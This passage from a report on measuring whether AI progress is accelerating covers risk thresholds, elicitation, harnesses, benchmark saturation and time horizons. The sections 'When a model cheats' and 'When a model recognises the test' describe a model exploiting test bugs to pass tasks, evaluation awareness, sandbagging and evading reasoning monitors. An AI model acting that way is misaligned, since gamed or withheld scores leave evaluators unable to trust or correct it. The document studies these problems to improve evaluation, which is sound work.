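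5. They have to say how sure they must be, and who has to prove what. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. A company that must prove a doubling would not act on this estimate, but one that must rule a doubling out would have to. OpenAI took the second approach to cyber risk in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in its next model.
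6. Someone has to decide, by a certain date. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being no safer. At OpenAI a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards to require. Critics would rather have outsiders decide.

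If the company thinks a miss would be four times as harmful as a false alarm, it should act at a probability of 20%.

The full rule might read: "We have crossed the threshold if there is at least a 20% chance that, over the past twelve months and at least four models, our best score on version 2 of the index rose twice as fast as it did between January 2022 and December 2025, and that AI caused at least half of the increase in pace. The head of safety decides within thirty days of each quarter's results. If there is no decision by then, we act as though we have crossed it." This wording settles what has to be estimated, though people can still disagree about how much of the increase AI caused.

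The baseline alone can reverse a verdict. Here are invented figures for a company that had little help from AI before 2026:

| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained on the index | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 22 |

One analyst averages the four earlier years, because a long period smooths out lucky spells. This gives a baseline of 9.5 points a year, so the company is now moving 2.3 times as fast and has crossed the threshold of two. Another analyst uses the fastest two-year stretch, because progress was already speeding up before AI helped and that speedup should not be attributed to the model. Her baseline is 12 points a year, so the company is moving 1.8 times as fast and has not crossed the threshold.

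Both baselines are sensible. The first resembles Anthropic's February 2026 wording, and the second resembles its July wording. But anyone who chooses between them after seeing the 22 is also choosing the verdict.

### How early to warn

An early-warning line marks the point at which a developer starts to prepare. It has to be set well below the dangerous level, because safeguards must already work when a model gets there. Google has used such lines in its cyber tests. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its "early warning alert threshold". Crossing such a line is a reason to test harder and start work on protections, but it does not mean that the model has reached the critical level.

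The distance between the warning line and the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve and how long the response takes. Let *T* be the time a company needs to notice the warning, decide what to do and finish its safeguards, and let *d* be the time the measured ability takes to double. The warning line should be the dangerous level divided by 2^(*T*/*d*).

Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. If the company tests every six months, takes a month to decide and needs five months to build its safeguards, *T* is twelve months in the worst case. Task length would double three times in that period, so the warning line belongs at 20 hours. Testing every three months would allow a line at about 34 hours. Anthropic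 lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because rushing made the tests worse. That is a fair reason, but a longer interval requires setting the warning line further below the danger level.

This formula assumes a smooth trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, the line would have to drop from 20 hours to 10. A single model can also jump over the gap. Mowshowitz describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress. The margin should therefore be at least as large as the biggest jump the developer has seen between two tests, plus an allowance for errors in the tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict what a given buffer would be worth.

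Anthropic's acceleration threshold is meant as an early warning. In the August Risk Report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic describes the most acute danger as an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Anthropic's example uses a baseline of ninefold a year, which is illustrative, not measured. Relative to that baseline, a thousandfold scaleup in a year is about 3.1 times the pace (ln 1000 / ln 9), and a ten-billionfold one is about 10.5 times.

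The lower end is uncomfortably close to a threshold of two. If the acceleration factor doubled every year, it would rise from 2 to 3.1 in about eight months. A company that needed six months of scores to be sure of the first doubling would have about two months left. Some of the precautions take much longer. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April 2026, but in Mowshowitz's judgement it was still not close to having all its planned measures in place that August.

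Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would gain about five months on the same assumptions, but it would also cause more false alarms. The near-doubling of pace that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 would have triggered it unless the company also checked whether AI was the cause. The first response should therefore be something that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as testing more often and starting the security work that takes longest. Delays and restrictions should be kept for a higher threshold.

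## Finding out what the model can do before scoring it

A written threshold is useful only if the company's tests show roughly what the model can do. A test score is normally a lower bound on ability, because a model can fail a problem it is able to solve if a tool breaks, time runs out, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer over its layout. A high score achieved without cheating can show that a model has crossed a threshold. Unless the testers tried hard to raise the score, a low one is not good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

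The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model got in on all 12 attempts. In December 2026, AISI warned that its results showed only the models' minimum capabilities, and that their real capabilities were probably greater.

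### How testers raise the score

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It begins with removing simple obstacles, such as answers in the wrong format and tools that don't work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first tries a new model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures before running the larger test set. The two sets are kept apart because someone who tries twenty harnesses on the real test and keeps the best score is partly selecting for luck. Refusals can also hide what a model can do. A model may decline a hacking task that it could easily do, so AISI tested versions of OpenAI's models without the public guardrails. Removing these obstacles mostly takes staff time, and testers can stop when the failures left on the dev set no longer come from the setup.

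The choice of harness often matters more. METR picks from general-purpose harnesses and products such as Claude Code and Codex, which AI companies built around their own models. Each candidate takes some engineering time and another run of the dev set. Once switching to a new harness improves results no more than rerunning the old one would, there is little point in trying others.

Testers can also let the model reason for longer, use more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) or make more attempts. METR runs each task six times and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would mainly help with the mixed group. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's network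 cost $168, so a hundred would cost about $17,000. Testers could reasonably keep doubling the budget until a doubling raises the score by less than the test's margin of error. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report that.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the same kind of task, takes more time and money. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that the computing typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for training GPT-4, which would put the cost of fine-tuning it between $5,000 and $500,000, not counting staff time. Testers can stop when the model's score on tasks they left out of the training no longer rises.

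Fine-tuning teaches a model new skills as well as revealing those it already has, so the fine-tuned score should appear separately. The score still matters for a safety threshold, because anyone who obtained the model could do the same cheap training. But fine-tuning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is harder to apply to work like choosing a new research direction. A fine-tuned score is therefore a better guide to the limits of a model's coding than of its research judgement.

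After each of these steps, someone should read the failed runs and separate the cases where the model had what it needed and still couldn't do the task from those where something avoidable got in its way. Testers should then rerun the avoidable failures. METR's test set produces about a thousand runs, and reading all of them at fifteen minutes each would take 250 hours, so testers can read a random sample of the failures instead. If a sample of 50 contains no avoidable failures, the true share of failures that were avoidable is probably below 6%, and the testers can move on.

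Testers can also stop once the model has crossed the threshold, because a higher score won't change the decision. If the model is still below it, they should continue until the gains have levelled off and the remaining gap is much larger than anything their recent efforts have added. A company that runs out of time before then can only report that it couldn't rule out the model reaching the threshold.

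### Two scores on the same day

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games, when it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they read some of the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

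OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised a conversation when it grew too long, a step called compaction. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a better score, but the explanation is convincing, partly because the ARC Prize Foundation later saw the same pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

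The Foundation ran Astra in September on a set of games that it does not publish. Its Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes that it chose to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
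|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the setup. With the adapter and no reasoning, it scored 34 points higher than its best result under the Standard harness. The better runs were also cheaper, so testers can't assume that the most expensive setup will get the best performance.

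Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with older models, because ARC Prize runs every company's models under the Standard harness. Sol's 7.8% also came from that harness. Astra's 99.9% is a better measure of what it can do, because that score comes from the kind of software that OpenAI designed for it and that customers can use. The higher score is the relevant one for a safety threshold.

Many people compared 99.9% with 7.8%, and so credited the new model with the effect of the new harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. As a rough correction, if the adapter had helped Sol on the unpublished games in the same proportion as OpenAI's version did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22% (7.8 × 38.3 / 13.3), which would still leave Astra with a very large lead.

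One objection is that a good enough harness solves the task itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run its own programs, and Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. That is a good reason to leave them out of comparisons with people who played without such tools, but they still matter when judging danger because an attacker would use the tools too.

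### What these improvements are worth

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure improvements made after the main training run in a common unit, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* scores 50%, and a new prompt raises its score to 60%. If a model without that prompt would need an amount *C′* to reach 60%, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the prompt raised the score as much as training with five times the computing would have.

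Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some were worth more than 20:

- Chain-of-thought prompting was worth more than 9 on many benchmarks. It made each answer about ten times as expensive.
- Having a second model choose the best of 100 candidate answers was worth more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark. It made each answer about 200 times as expensive.
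- Training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 at following instructions, and nothing on many other language tests.

As the last example shows, a gain on one benchmark doesn't make a model better at everything. Combining several techniques also doesn't simply multiply their gains. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments, could often calculate only a minimum gain, and had little confidence in any single estimate. They sensibly suggested that the margin below the dangerous level should also allow for later improvements to the model.

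These figures are out of date, because the models in the survey were far weaker than today's and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into training. No newer survey in the same unit seems to have replaced this one. The closest substitute is a set of measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026, showing how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though they were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

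The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Even if Mowshowitz is right, later training now includes far more than the cheap techniques of 2023, so his conclusion doesn't update the old estimates. It does suggest that a company shouldn't judge a model by a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, because on this evidence GPT-5.2 would have looked much like GPT-4 at that stage.

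### When a model cheats

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if its successes are real. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task disallowed. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

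The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as either failure or success requires a guess about whether Sol could have done the task properly. Discarding the runs avoids that guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, because its tests contain too few tasks of that length.

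The spread matters a great deal for anyone looking for a break in the trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is at least 24 times as long. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

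METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion was probably right, but the trend can't be used as evidence that a model hasn't broken it.

METR thinks prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Testers can therefore fix the bug, state the rule more clearly and rerun the task, which may give them a usable result for a task they would otherwise have to discard. These fixes won't solve everything. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

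### When a model recognises the test

A model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously tidy task. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which makes a safety test misleading. It might also do worse on purpose, known as sandbagging, perhaps because it has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or more training.

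Sandbagging lowers a model's score, and more testing can't correct the error. Suppose an old model can solve 60% of a set of tasks and tries its best. A new model can solve 80% but deliberately fails a quarter of the ones it can solve. Both score 60%, and repeating the test would only make the testers more confident that nothing had changed. If stronger models are also better at recognising tests, the error will grow from one version to the next, and a real acceleration could look like a plateau.

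There is some evidence that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, and found that it could underperform without being caught. This shows that Astra can sandbag when set up to do so, not that it did so in its ordinary tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the next version showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading the monitors in some tests. He also worried that a slight fall in its scores on some biology tests might be sandbagging, though a fall that small could just as easily be chance.

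METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in Sol too, but it found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating, it would probably also detect something worse. For the same reason, METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide it. This is sensible, but it makes a clean result hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour.

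Fine-tuning can help because it depends less on the model's cooperation than prompting does. Testers train the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, which works against any habit of failing deliberately. A model that already has the ability should recover it after relatively few examples, while one that lacks it should improve slowly or not at all. If careful fine-tuning produces almost no gain, simple sandbagging on that kind of task is much less likely.

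It can't rule out everything:

- Testers need correct solutions, or at least a way to recognise them. They may have neither for the hardest research problems, where a hidden ability would matter most.
- The effect may be narrow. A model could stop underperforming on the kind of task it was trained on and continue to do so elsewhere.
- With reinforcement learning, a model could avoid ever trying the successful approach. The training would then have no success to reward.
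- A large gain is ambiguous. The model may have been holding back, the earlier prompts may have been poor, or the training may have taught it something new.

Testers can check their fine-tuning method by first training a copy of a model to fail at tasks it does well. If the method can't restore the ability in that copy, it wouldn't be much use against real sandbagging either. Success would be encouraging, but a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be harder to correct than one recently trained to do it.

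### Comparing an old model with a new one

To compare the old and new models fairly, testers should give both the same elicitation effort, with equal staff time, spending, numbers of attempts and fine-tuning, and report each model's best result. The harnesses can differ, because one that suits the old model may hold the new one back. Testers should also publish a score for both models under one common harness, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from the harness.

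In practice this means retesting the old model with current methods. Suppose it scored 40% a year ago, and the new model scores 60% with this year's methods. If the old model now reaches 55% with the same methods, only 5 points of the apparent 20-point gain come from the new model. The rest come from a year of learning how to use such models. A large improvement can also look small if staff have spent months adjusting their software to the old model and run the new one in it unchanged.

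Retesting may also show that the benchmark has stopped being useful. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is the vendor's own figure, and it may not hold up under ARC Prize's conditions. If it does, Opus 5 and Astra perform equally well on it at their best, and finding out which is more capable will require a harder test.

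## Choosing tests that still separate strong models

A test starts to saturate, and stops separating strong models, well before they score close to 100%. The formula behind the ECI explains why.

### Why scores flatten near the top

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses for the index. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each test *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty:

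score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope of the curve relating score to ability depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, because a small gain in ability takes a model from solving a few of them to solving most.

Here is what happens on three tests with a slope of 0.15 when a model gains 10 points of ability, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year:

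| Test | Difficulty relative to the old model | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 points below | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Well matched | 5 points above | 32% | 68% |
| Very hard | 30 points above | 1.1% | 4.7% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row. If each test has 100 questions, chance typically shifts the difference between the two models by about 2.4 points on the easy and very hard tests and by 6.6 points on the well-matched one. A gain of 3.6 points could therefore be luck, but a gain of 36 could not.

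The slope also determines how long a test stays useful. With a slope of 0.15, a model has to gain 39 points to go from 5% to 95%, which takes about two and a half years at the recent rate. With a slope of 0.4, it has to gain only 15 points, which takes a year. Steep tests separate models of similar ability better, but they stop being useful sooner. A developer can separate similar models for longer by using several steep tests of different difficulty, including some on which its present model scores only 10% or 20%.

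### Joining many tests on one scale

No single test measures both GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra well, so the ECI links tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose two tests have a slope of 0.15. Model A scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Solving the formula backwards puts A 14.6 points above the old test's difficulty and 9.2 points below the new one's. Model B takes only the new test and scores 80%, which puts it 9.2 points above that test's difficulty and about 18.5 points above A. The formula also predicts that B would score 99.3% on the old test, so the developer would learn almost nothing by running B on it.

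Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, so they fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI's published index uses a different, easier-to-read scale.

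The links between tests are weakest at the hardest end, where few models have taken the newest tests and most of those scored near zero. A score near zero shows that a test is too hard for the model but gives little information about how much too hard. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Small differences in these scores also change the estimate of a model's ability too much. On a 50-problem test with a slope of 0.15, solving two problems instead of one raises the estimate by almost 5 points, or four months of progress. Results from other tests normally reduce this effect, but not if the strong models have saturated them all.

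The choice of hard tests can change which model comes first. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. If the only hard tests left were in mathematics, Astra's overall lead would probably look larger than it is.

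A developer can strengthen the links between old and new tests by running a few old models on each new test. This costs little and is the only way to check a long trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* identifies the shortage of benchmarks that span many generations of models as the main limit on its analysis.

Even a well-linked scale may not have equal units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Ten points at the bottom of the ECI may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten at the top. This objection is fair, and the formula doesn't resolve it. Ho and colleagues give their scale some practical meaning by comparing it with time horizons, and they found that ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm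 of the horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that the horizon at 80% success doubles with about every five ECI points.

### How to calculate a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve is again logistic, but the logarithm of the time a person needs takes the place of difficulty:

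chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

METR originally put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, the "4 hours and 50 minutes" that METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *47* (2026). The 80% horizon was 27 minutes. METR has since revised its estimates, but this pair is enough to recover the slope:

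1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.
2. The ratio of the two horizons is 289/27, or 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings.
3. The slope *β* is therefore 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405 per doubling.

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.405), or about two thirds. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a sixteen-hour one. So a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can still fail shorter tasks and complete longer ones. The same curve puts the 95% horizon at about two minutes, though estimates that far from the middle are very sensitive to the shape of the curve.

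A 50% success rate may be good enough when someone checks each result and can easily discard the bad ones. But if an agent works unattended through five tasks overnight, each depending on the one before, a 50% chance of success on each gives it only a 3% chance of finishing all five. An 80% chance on each raises that to 33%. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* adds that the required success rate should be higher where failure has serious consequences or where the user can't easily tell that the work is wrong.

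The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5 at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, more than doubled the 50% horizon but added only two minutes to the 80% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar split in later models and suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figures. Whatever the cause, a company that published only the 50% figure would give the wrong impression of how long the model can be left to work alone.

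Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a set of tasks that seems used up when the required success rate is 50% still leaves models plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. Raising the required rate is the easiest way to keep an old suite useful. It works only if the tasks are sound, because even a perfect model could not reach 95% if one task in ten were impossible.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His strongest point is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. A program scores them, they involve no other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. This matters less for the trend in horizons than for their length. If every human time were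 twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because models may be improving faster on tidy work than on messy work.

### What METR found in November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. By then its estimates for the best models were very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model passes nearly every task, the data hardly restrict the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks.

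On 20 November, METR published results for public models on its new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress was still rapid. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to 160 in about seven months.

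The models did much worse on the suite's tests of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is a floor, which is as uninformative for ranking models as a ceiling because it can't show which model is closest to succeeding. The task would still show very clearly when one did succeed.

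Kinniment and colleagues add an index called the MCI, robustness checks, diagnostics for the time-horizon curve and an account of how they estimated difficulty. These checks matter more than they did in 2025, because METR estimated how long the longest tasks would take people. Suppose the estimates are right for short tasks but double the true time for long ones. A horizon that appears to double every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times in a year. If one of those doublings came from this error, the true doubling time would be over five months. A developer copying this approach should recalculate its horizon with the estimated lengths of the longest tasks halved, and again with each group of similar tasks removed in turn. If the horizon changes a lot, the developer should publish the range.

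Developers can also check how well a system does real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each range is represented by its midpoint, a logistic curve through these two results crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below a working week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

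In a similar comparison at 80% success, Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the famous time-horizon charts are wrong about the real world. The gap is real, but part of it comes from which tasks were chosen and which people the task times assume, since a company's expert may need much less time than the skilled outsiders METR uses. OpenAI's success rates also rose quickly, from 23% in March to 46% in October on the two-to-four-hour tasks. A long horizon on a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can do a week of research alone, but it can still show that one model is stronger than another.

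### Tests that ran out and tests that were broken

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48, or 13%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

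OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so people reasonably wondered whether its scores were honest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives enough detail for a rough check. Across two runs combined, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 it had (11%). There is no sign that access helped, though the numbers are small.

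The scores of 13% and 97.6% aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between. Its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Some errors had long been visible. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a nonsensical formula in the first public example problem. Apparently nobody had reported it, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake. Not all errors make a problem unanswerable, but those that do lower the highest score a model can legitimately get.

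SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, had a similar fault. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

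A false ceiling like this makes progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 90% to 98% on the sound problems would go from about 75% to 82% on the full set. Scores clustered around 80% could suggest that models had stopped getting better at coding, when the best ones already passed nearly every problem that could be passed. But OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Developers should therefore check for memorised answers when a model scores above the ceiling.

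Developers can find most of these faults by having experts read the problems that every strong model fails. The experts should also read a random sample of the other problems, because OpenAI's 59.4% figure covers only those it had reason to suspect. After removing the faulty problems, developers need to rescore older models on the corrected set, or part of the new model's apparent gain will come from the corrections.

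### What can replace a saturated test

**Longer tasks** are closest to the work a company cares about, but they are expensive. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the cost of building and validating them keeps rising. If three people each do a 160-hour task at $100 an hour, timing that task costs $48,000, and timing fifty such tasks costs $2.4 million. Estimating the times instead saves most of the money but adds the errors described above. Developers also have to choose between tasks that a program can score, which are tidier than real work, and tasks that need human judges, who are slow and may disagree.

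**Unsolved problems** can test models beyond what the test's writers know. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom picked from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI companies had already announced solutions to several Erdős problems, but an announcement doesn't show how many problems a model failed or how much the company spent. The benchmark gives every model one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time.

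A full run therefore costs at most $20,400. Of the five AI systems tested, only Astra solved any problems, and its 3% score represents two of the 68. If we treat the 68 as a sample from a larger set of similar problems, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but the results can't show what a company would achieve by spending $30,000 on one problem. Failures are also hard to interpret, since nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

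The problems can also get solved, and future models may have read the solutions. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 (Epoch AI, 2026), though the models tested so far had all finished learning from public data before those solutions appeared. A proof of a minor conjecture may also matter to almost nobody. For its separate set of open problems, Epoch AI tries to deal with this by asking mathematicians to sort the problems by significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). Their opinions are subjective, but a count of solved problems would give a minor result the same weight as a major theorem.

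**Unfamiliar environments**, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, test whether a model can learn rules that nobody has explained to it. Designers have to invent each environment, human players have to confirm that it is fair, and the test's owner has to keep some environments secret so that developers can't train on them. Even then, the test can quickly become too easy to separate strong models, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Success also doesn't show that a model can do useful work, because real jobs require years of accumulated knowledge that these games deliberately leave out.

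**Contests between models** have no fixed ceiling, because the opponents improve too. In the Elo system, which chess uses, the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference between two ratings, so the opponent's rating takes the place of a test's difficulty. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The main drawback is the number of matches required. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so playing 100 matches per pair takes 19,000 matches. Contests judged by human vote also require recruiting voters, who may prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer.

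Ratings are also only relative. If every model became twice as capable, no rating would change, so a contest alone can't show that a model has crossed an absolute threshold. Keeping a frozen older model in the pool as an anchor helps until the new models beat it 99% of the time. By then that comparison has saturated too, and the developer needs a stronger anchor.

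## Telling a jump or a change of pace from the trend

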